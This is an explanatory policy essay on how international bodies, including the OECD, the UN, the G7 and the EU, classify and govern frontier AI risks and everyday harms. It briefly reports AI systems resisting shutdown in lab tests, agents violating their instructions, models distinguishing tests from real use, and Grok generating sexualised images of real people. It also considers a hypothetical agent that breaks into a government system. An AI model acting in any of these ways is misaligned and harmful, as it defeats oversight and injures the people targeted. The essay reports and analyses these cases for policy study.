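# How international bodies define and respond to frontier and everyday AI risks

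## Background: two kinds of AI risk and the bodies that deal with them

Governments work together, often with companies and researchers, to identify and limit the dangers of AI. This cooperation in its present form dates from 2019, when a group of mostly rich democracies agreed on the first intergovernmental principles on AI. It deals with two kinds of danger. Frontier risks are possible severe, large-scale harms from the abilities of the most advanced systems, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Everyday harms, such as sexual deepfakes and discrimination by hiring software, come from AI already in use. Researchers often call these harms "socio-technical" because they arise from the system together with the people and institutions around it.

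### One case of each

In 2025 several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. They released the models anyway, with extra safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review advised by experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the evidence behind that caution. The best models came close to expert scores or exceeded them on tests that resemble parts of weapons development. Controlled studies suggested that AI gives a would-be weapon-maker substantially more help than the internet alone, though larger studies have yet to confirm this. Nobody knows how far this help would go in overcoming the material obstacles, and an experiment to find out would be expensive and face legal and ethical limits. Experts also disagree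 about whether AI mainly helps trained people work faster or makes weapons development possible for people with no training.

The everyday case began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X started asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) puts the number of sexualised images of women at at least 1.8 million. Grok produced them in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

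The figure for children is less certain. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to help sort a sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had made. It judged 12,995 of them sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that is roughly 23,000 images. If the sample was random, chance alone would allow anything from about 19,000 to 28,000, and sorting mistakes add further uncertainty. Even the low end of that range is appalling, but 23,000 is an estimate, and Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, presents it as a minimum by writing of "at least" 23,000 images.

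Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, as did the European Commission under the Digital Services Act. This EU law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own services. X had filed three annual reports under it. Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026, the week a separate EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect.

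The worst outcome of the weapons case is mass death in many countries at once. Each Grok image harms one identifiable person, and the total harm is large because there are so many images. An AI-assisted biological attack has not happened, and no one can put a defensible probability on one, so the evidence about it consists of test scores and expert judgement. The Grok images already exist, and the evidence about them includes samples, lawsuits and victims who can testify.

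The people at risk differ too. Women make up the vast majority of targets of deepfake pornography, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 researchers. An engineered pathogen could reach people who have never used a chatbot. The panel also considers the global South more exposed to AI misuse in general because it has less capacity to absorb and contain the damage.

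Bengio and colleagues call the policy problem posed by frontier risks an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave their populations exposed if they wait for proof. The dilemma applies much less to the Grok case, where the facts were public within weeks but enforcement has been slow.

### Basic terms

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, or be adapted to do them, unlike a program that only reads eye scans. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though official texts draw the boundary in different places. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by capability and rejects a fixed threshold of computing power. Its definition also includes specialised models, and agents and robots that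 run on frontier models. The label describes the technology and does not determine the kind of harm. Grok, for example, is a general-purpose system, but the harm it caused to the people in those photographs was an everyday one.

Loss of control, the other standard example of a frontier risk, is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to cause it but were improving in them.

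International instruments can be legally binding, as a treaty is on the states that ratify it, or non-binding. Most of what governments have agreed on AI is weaker than a treaty. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a 38-member economic forum, issues both kinds of instrument. Its Decisions legally bind every member that does not abstain. Its Recommendations have no legal force, but they carry a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best to follow them. For AI, the members chose a Recommendation, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The wording of non-binding texts can later become law, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the revised OECD Recommendation.

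An intergovernmental body has states as its members, while a multistakeholder body also includes companies, researchers and civil society. A recent example of a multistakeholder body is the AI for Good Global Commission of July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a group of about 44 that includes heads of state, UN agency heads and executives from firms such as Nvidia and Amazon. The distinction is getting blurry. The G7 is intergovernmental, but in June 2026 its leaders discussed regulation over lunch with the heads of AI companies.

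The World Bank sorts countries each year into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income groups, based on national income per person. "Lower-income countries" here means all countries below the high-income group. "Global South" is a looser political label with no agreed list of members.

### The main bodies

| Body | Members | Powers on AI | Mostly handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Non-binding resolutions; can create new bodies | Both kinds, with stress on development |
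| UN Security Council | 15 states, five with a veto | Can bind all UN members | Threats to peace, military AI |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | UN agency of states, with companies and universities as sector members | Voluntary technical standards | Everyday harm, access |
| UNESCO | UN agency for education, science and culture; 193 states in 2021 | Non-binding recommendation | Everyday harm |
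| OECD with the Global Partnership on AI | 38 OECD states; the Partnership adds others, such as India | Non-binding recommendation, shared data | Both, everyday harm first |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, UK, US; the EU takes part | Declarations, voluntary code for developers | Frontier risk, child safety |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Declarations | Everyday harm, development |
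| BRICS | Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members | Declarations | Development, access |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; its AI treaty is open to others | Treaty, binding on states that ratify | Everyday harm to rights and democracy |
| African Union | 55 states | Non-binding continental strategy | Development, everyday harm |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Government testing bodies of nine countries and the EU at its launch in 2024 | No legal powers; joint tests | Frontier risk |

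International bodies that include nearly every state work mainly on everyday harm and development. Small groups without legal power have handled most of the work on frontier risk. The UN Security Council could in principle bind all member states, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, can each veto its decisions.

The European Union is missing from the table because it is more than a forum. It makes law for its member states and can enforce that law against companies, as it is doing with X. Two newer ventures are also missing. Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. The following month, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

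### From the OECD principles to the Global Digital Compact

The earliest of these texts grew out of worries about trust in ordinary AI products. An expert group of more than 50 people from government, business, trade unions and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and the OECD Council adopted the resulting Recommendation in May 2019. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the OECD's 36 members at the time and six other countries, including Argentina and Brazil, signed up. A month later the G20 leaders, including those of China and India, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the Recommendation, so the OECD's wording reached well beyond its membership.

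UNESCO followed in November 2021 with a non-binding Recommendation on the ethics of AI. All 193 member states adopted it, including China and the United Kingdom, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. It was the broadest agreement on everyday harms, but it did not include the United States, which had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and is where most of the leading AI companies are based.

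Neither text focused on frontier systems. International attention turned to them in 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had shown the public what general-purpose AI could do. The G7 began work on a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. In November the United Kingdom hosted governments at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit, whose declaration stated that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". The Bletchley Declaration also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy. But the scientific report that the summit led to has since narrowed its scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, while the 2026 edition leaves them out and concentrates on risks at the frontier.

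The OECD also moved slightly toward addressing frontier risks in May 2024, when its members revised the Recommendation to add that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that threatens undue harm.

Many states had no part in the G7 or OECD work, and their forum was the General Assembly. In September 2024, at the Summit of the Future in New York, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy, from internet access to data. Its fifth and last objective concerns AI. Under it, governments promised to create an independent scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI governance.

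They were more careful about money and did not require any government to promise a sum. In the relevant passage, which the ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* reproduces, they looked mainly to private investors and philanthropy to pay for capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, data, computing power and institutions that AI requires. They also asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options", taking account of an earlier proposal for a Global Fund on AI.

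The General Assembly established both institutions by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe all 193 member states as taking part, but the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027. The dialogue has no mandate beyond that session, as participants pointed out in a policy discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise.

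Almost 22 months passed between the Compact and the first session. According to one study that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months in recent years. Even at the slower rate, that length would have grown more than eightfold between the Compact and the session.

### Risk crosses borders, capacity does not

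Grok's maker is American, but the people in the photographs lived in many countries, so authorities as far apart as London and Kuala Lumpur investigated the same product. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, spreads across borders even more easily, and its developer cannot recall it after release. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the disease could also cross borders, wherever the company was registered.

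The means to build and examine such systems are concentrated in very few places. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that in 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China held 15% and the rest of the world held 10%. A cluster is a large group of linked chips for training or running AI. Notable new models that year were somewhat less concentrated, with 59 from institutions in the United States, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. Private firms produced 91% of them.

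The computing figures cover only known clusters, so they would leave out a large secret facility. They are also based on where the machines are, rather than who uses them. A company in Nairobi can rent chips in Virginia, though the supplier can cut it off. The American share does not make the United States self-sufficient, because one European company, ASML, dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in East Asia dominates the manufacture of the chips.

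Computing power is in short supply, and so are people who can check what AI systems do. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, and the governments that do test these models mostly see the data that developers choose to share. The UN panel therefore treats the AI divide as a matter of both access to the technology and influence over it.

Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, so some of the harm falls on speakers of those languages. A safeguard designed for American bank fraud may also miss a scam that uses mobile money in East Africa. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues examined had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses.

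Countries can gain leverage from a large market as well as from computing power. The EU is in the group that shares the last 10% of that power, but it can still investigate X and ban a category of product because companies want its customers. A poor country with a small market can do neither with much effect, so collective bodies are its main route to influence. UN Trade and Development, the UN's trade agency, counted 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that took no part in the major discussions on AI governance. That count predates the Geneva session, and attendance has widened since, but attending does not provide a ministry with staff who can test a model.

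## How official texts separate frontier risks from everyday harms

A ministry with few AI staff has to decide which problems to take to which body, and the choice depends partly on how official texts classify the harm. An engineered pathogen is clearly a frontier risk, and a harmful image generated by Grok is clearly an everyday harm. Many cases in between are harder to classify, and the main international and national texts classify them differently.

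### Four ways of sorting the same risks

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", so a program that only designs proteins could qualify. The signatories worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They expected the danger to come from deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control", and they saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration covers fairness, bias and privacy in a separate paragraph. Both the United States and China signed it, so this is a rare definition of frontier AI that the two leading AI powers share.

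In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues sort risks by cause instead:

- Malicious use covers scams and sexual deepfakes, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions cover unreliable output and loss of control.
- Systemic risks, in this report's sense, come from wide use of AI across society and the economy, and include lost jobs and weakened human autonomy.

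All of these count as "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. But the three categories do not separate frontier risks from everyday harms, since malfunctions include both an invented legal citation and an AI system that nobody can switch off.

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk uses of AI and another for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The first places duties on anyone who supplies or uses AI in listed fields, such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control, however simple the software. In EU law, "systemic risk" means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, but the term can have a different meaning in the International AI Safety Report. The Act also bans a few practices outright.

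China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document that a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, classifies risks by their origin. The revised version has three classes: risks inherent in the technology, such as flawed models and poisoned data; risks from its application; and knock-on effects on society, such as unemployment. It has no separate frontier category and lists warnings about weapons knowledge and AI escaping human control alongside ordinary harms. The framework also grades risks by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use.

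Only the Bletchley signatories and the EU distinguish the most capable models from other AI, and the EU's distinction determines legal duties. In its submission to the UN's Global Dialogue, the OECD warned that differing definitions and risk classes raise compliance costs and make efforts to reduce risk less effective. It recommends its own classification framework, which distinguishes AI applications by their potential impact on people, society and the planet. That framework would help with software used in hiring, but it is less obviously suited to a model with thousands of applications, most of them unknown when the developer releases it.

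### Training compute

The EU separates frontier models from others mainly by training compute, the number of calculations that go into making a model. *Article 51* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, and 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

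To make these numbers easier to interpret, the table converts them into time on a cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second without a break. Leading developers have much larger clusters, so their training runs are shorter.

| Operations | What the number marks | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | One EU sign that a model is general-purpose at all | 7 hours |
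| 10²⁵ | EU presumption of systemic risk, in the EU's sense | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ | Threshold in California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | 9½ months |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ | Highest estimate for any model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 7½ years |

The lowest figure comes from Commission guidelines summarised in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The highest is the research group Epoch AI's estimate, which Our World in Data published in December 2026.

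Compute is a useful test because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, so regulators can act before the model exists. The amount is also hard to dispute, unlike a score on a contested benchmark. But regulators care about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that.

In December 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, showed that training compute can be a poor proxy for capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives internal training data that companies normally keep secret. Most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The total includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a company clarification relayed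 in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, most of this year's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This is a serious problem for California's threshold of 10²⁶ and a much smaller one for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. Anthropic's statement does not show whether any leading Claude model was also below 10²⁵. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the higher threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead since June 2026, according to the same report. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because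 it trains more efficiently.

The lower threshold will have the same problem later if training keeps getting more efficient. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 9 × 10²⁵ operations today would need 3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 10²⁵ after two. At that point, an equally dangerous model would no longer trigger the EU's presumption.

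A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. According to Our World in Data, the compute behind notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a developer at a tenth of the EU's threshold would reach it in about 19 months, even if its model is mediocre by then. The test also depends on disclosure, and about half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

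BackslashN also worries about the consequences for proposed treaties that would monitor large computing clusters to verify that nobody is training a dangerous model. If frontier training needs less compute than outsiders assumed, more unmonitored clusters are big enough to do it. That seems right, though 10²⁵ operations still take 10,000 good chips about a month, which is far beyond an amateur's means.

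EU lawmakers anticipated some of this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must also update the threshold when necessary to reflect technical progress. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission describes 10²⁵ as an initial threshold and expects the set of covered models to change. The EU therefore uses compute as a first filter, which works only if officials are willing to override it.

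### Measured capability, severity and field of use

The obvious alternative is to measure ability directly. The Bletchley definition does depend on ability, but it compares each model with the best of its day. This helps identify new dangers but makes it hard to keep track of old ones. A model that could help with weapons in 2025 may be far from the frontier by 2027 and still be just as able to help with them. If its weights are open, anyone may still be running it.

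An absolute scale would avoid this, if a reliable one existed. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Kaplan welcomed the data but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code by practising. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

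Loss can also fall without a matching gain in capability. The evaluation group METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, with no matching acceleration in measured capabilities. Nobody has a settled explanation. Kaplan also warned that a cap on loss alone would tempt developers to do more reinforcement learning, which could make models less safe. Anthropic's counterproposal combines tests of finished models with measures of how well they evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors.

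Tests of finished models also have problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. Some models can also tell a test from real use. Capability thresholds are closer than compute thresholds to what regulators care about, but these problems make them harder to enforce against a company that disputes the result.

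Severity, which looks like the most natural test because people usually mean catastrophic risk when they speak of frontier risk, works for single events but badly for small harms in huge numbers. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and about one chatbot conversation in four reportedly concerns health or wellness, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. If each user had one conversation a week, that would be 250 million health conversations. If, purely for illustration, one in a million of those led to a serious injury, there would be 250 injuries a week, or 13,000 a year, though no one would call any single injury a catastrophe.

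Severity is also unknown until something has happened, unless a regulator accepts forecasts. For loss of control, forecasts are all there is.

Classifying AI by field of use suits software built for one purpose, such as a program that ranks job applicants, which the EU's list covers as hiring software. A general-purpose chatbot has no single field. The UN panel gives the example of health care, where the same system may reduce a doctor's paperwork and also answer a patient's question about symptoms. A mistake in the second task could much more easily be fatal. A supplier who describes the product as a general assistant may avoid the strict rules for medical software, even if millions of people use it for medical advice.

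### Three cases

Classifying the same three events under each text makes the differences easiest to see. The first is a deepfake nude image of a real woman. In the second, a general chatbot gives a parent health advice in a language with little training data and recommends a dangerous dose. In the third, an AI agent, a system that plans and acts with little supervision, enters a government computer system without permission.

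| Text | Sexual deepfake | Unsafe health advice | Agent enters government system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Everyday: "deceptive content" | Everyday: safety and fairness in health | Frontier: cybersecurity or control |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malicious use | Malfunction: reliability | Malicious use if someone ordered it; malfunction if not |
| EU AI Act | Ban on nudification tools | Usually not high-risk, unless the supplier intends a medical use | Systemic risk, in the EU's sense, if the model qualifies |
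| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Application risk | Inherent risk: unreliable output | Application risk if someone ordered it; otherwise closest to its warning about loss of human control |

Deepfakes are the standard example of an everyday harm, but the International AI Safety Report, which covers frontier risks, also includes them. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to "emerging" risks but kept non-consensual sexual images because better image models make them easier to produce. "Emerging" here describes the technology, since the harm itself is already well documented.

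The health case is the most likely to be no one's responsibility. The governments at Bletchley affirmed that fairness and safety matter, but that affirmation is not binding. If the model is above the EU's compute threshold, its developer must assess large-scale risks, but one wrong dose is unlikely to count as one. The AI Act would in any case be of limited use to a parent in northern Nigeria, because it covers AI supplied or used in the EU. None of the four schemes has a category for the language gap, even though that gap makes this failure more likely for a Hausa speaker than for an English speaker.

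How to classify a break-in by an AI agent depends on intent. If a criminal ordered it, it is a cyberattack, and police have procedures for that. If the agent decided on it while pursuing a harmless goal, it is an early form of loss of control, and the developer has to explain it. An official who discovers the intrusion may not know which it was. This uncertainty matters in practice because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports growing evidence of agents violating their instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have also broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

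### The case for two categories

Despite these overlaps, the distinction is worth keeping because the two kinds of risk are supported by different kinds of evidence, as with Grok and the weapons tests. Regulators would never act on frontier risks if they required counted cases for both kinds, but they could ban almost anything if they accepted laboratory studies and theory for both.

Frontier risks and everyday harms also differ in who can act on them. The European Commission notes that a handful of companies develop the models that pose systemic risk as the EU defines it. A few dozen competent officials could in principle supervise all of these companies. Everyday harms involve many employers, hospitals, banks, schools and websites, most of which have never trained a model.

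The remedies also differ. A woman can sue over a deepfake, and a court can order the site to remove it and pay damages. Compensation after an engineered pandemic would be nearly meaningless, so the useful measures come before a model is released, such as testing, security and withholding the model if it is dangerous. Public health agencies similarly separate infection control in hospitals from high-security laboratories, though both deal with germs.

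### The case against: shared causes and accumulating harm

Both kinds of harm often have the same causes, which is a problem for this argument. A company rushing to release a model does less testing, whether for bioweapons risks or in languages such as Hausa. An agent that ignores an instruction may delete a customer's files or break into a ministry's computer systems, depending on what it can access. If governments made developers test more thoroughly and report failures, both kinds of harm would decrease.

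Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who also contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, goes further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), arguing that everyday harms could themselves add up to the end of civilisation. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic decline. Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, the "decisive" hypothesis. In the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

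The mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small disturbance, such as a faulty model, spreads through the systems that depend on it. Feedback then amplifies the disturbance, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Past some threshold, another small shock causes a large, sudden change. Power grids and financial markets have failed in roughly this way.

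Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imagined 2040. Manipulation has made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For example, people who distrust every source of information are hard to organise against anything.

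Kasirzadeh's argument succeeds against a strict separation of everyday harms from frontier risks. It describes a coherent way for everyday harms to lead to catastrophe, and anyone who dismisses present harms as minor by definition has to explain why that could not happen. The argument is much weaker as a forecast. The imagined 2040 also contains AI-designed pathogens and attacks on national power grids, which are frontier risks by almost anyone's definition, so it does not show that everyday harms would be enough without them. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds are. The paper's comparison with climate change is helpful, but climate scientists can add up greenhouse gas emissions in tonnes, while deepfakes, lost jobs and distrust have no common unit. Societies also repair themselves, as Kasirzadeh accepts by allowing for partial recoveries along the way.

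Officials could reasonably keep separate rules for separate remedies but share the evidence. If harms accumulate, a rise in small failures would be a useful early warning for the officials who test frontier models. The UN panel already assesses sexual deepfakes, health chatbots, AI agents that don't follow instructions and possible catastrophe in one report.

### Do frontier warnings distract from present harms?

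Many critics object more to where the definitions direct attention than to the definitions themselves. In June 2023, as Britain prepared for the Bletchley summit, a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later the *Washington Post* called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical" and quoted critics who found the claims closer to religion than research. Some critics also question technology companies' motives, arguing that talk of future superintelligence suits these companies because it draws attention away from what their products do now.

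*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies the complaint to poorer countries, arguing that the choice between doomsday and immediate harm, as people in rich countries usually frame it, does not adequately describe the harms facing the global South. It mentions Kenya, where disinformation campaigns did damage before large language models existed. *WHO and artificial intelligence*, a study of the World Health Organization, notes similar criticism that dramatic accounts of AI are speculative and hide political motives.

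*Big bang, low bar* responds that cala risk "hypothetical" is not a sufficient reason to drop the subject, because the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This principle is sound, and it is why people buy fire insurance. But it does not determine how much attention officials should give a remote catastrophe when they also have to deal with deepfakes.

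In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about catastrophe reduce concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read five news headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

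The doomsday headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the February study they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the June study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whatever they had read.

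One result does point toward distraction. In the May study, people who had read doomsday headlines rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, which doesn't prove there was no effect. But the larger June study found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within what chance could produce, so the May result was probably noise. "No consistent evidence of distraction" is a fair summary, though the paper's title is slightly stronger.

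The design also lets people report more worry about everything, because separate rating scales don't make them choose between concerns. By distraction, the critics mean that attention is scarce, so time spent on one subject leaves less for others. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also weak exposure compared with years of news coverage.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential. If that holds generally, warnings about existential risk are not distracting the public from present harms, because they have little effect on the public.

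Diplomats face tighter limits than voters on how many AI risks they can address. A summit lasts a fixed number of hours, people will read only so many paragraphs of a communiqué, and a small foreign ministry may have one official for the whole subject. An agenda can therefore shift toward frontier risk while voters still care mostly about jobs and deepfakes, and surveys of voters would not detect the shift.

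The wording of the Bletchley Declaration gives the critics some support. On bias, privacy and fairness, the governments "welcome" existing efforts and "affirm the necessity and urgency" of addressing the issues. They commit to specific work only on frontier risk, where they "resolve to intensify and sustain" cooperation, set a two-part agenda and promise to support a research network. The governments reply that other forums, such as UNESCO and the OECD, were already addressing everyday harms, while nobody was coordinating on frontier risk. Evidence on whether governments moved staff and money from everyday harms to frontier risk after 2023, or added new resources for frontier risk, would help decide between these readings.

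## How scientific panels weigh the evidence

How much attention frontier risk deserves depends partly on the strength of the evidence, which few ministries can judge for themselves. Governments have therefore set up two international assessments. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit and covers the most capable AI systems. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers nearly everything except military AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

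### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The leaders at Bletchley wanted an evidence base on general-purpose AI that many countries could share, and the first full edition of the resulting report came out in January 2025. For the 2026 edition, more than 30 writers drafted the text and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A later draft went to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies and an Expert Advisory Panel. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which make the systems whose dangers the report covers.

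Twenty-nine countries nominated members of the advisory panel, as did the UN, the OECD and the EU. Bengio and colleagues list China, India, Kenya and Ukraine among the countries but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American universities. The nominees give technical feedback, but the writers decide what to do with it, and Bengio has final responsibility. No government approves the text, though the British government owns the copyright and supplies much of the secretariat through its AI Security Institute.

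Where experts disagree, the writers describe the dispute. On employment, for example, they explain that some economists expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, while others expect automation to reduce employment and wages significantly. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including the chair. Readers therefore can't tell which contributors are on which side.

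The report covers only general-purpose AI, so a program that only ranks job applicants is outside its scope. But it uses the term broadly and includes models that predict the structure of many kinds of molecule, because biologists can adapt these models to other tasks, such as finding where a drug would bind.

Its main finding on capabilities is that they are "jagged". Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still made mistakes when counting objects in a picture. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. On risk, the writers consider the evidence solid for harm from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity risks. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, they had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. No safeguard works well enough alone, so they favour several layers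 of protection.

All of this evidence dates from before December 2025, and some of it is now out of date. The writers found that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, but agents can now finish much longer ones.

The report is for policymakers. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords, and Bengio presented the findings at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) summarises the discussion there, whose participants included Singapore's digital minister and the director of the British AI Security Institute.

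### How the UN panel got its 40 members

The UN panel has a more formal basis. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, through resolution 79/325, to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI once a year and to issue shorter thematic briefs when it considers them necessary. More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 seats, according to Particle News' *UN General Assembly Approves 40-Member AI Panel Over U.S. Objection*. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a list to the Assembly. The members, who include two Americans and two Chinese nationals, come from all five UN regional groups and serve for three years in a personal capacity.

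The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States demanded one on the appointments. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

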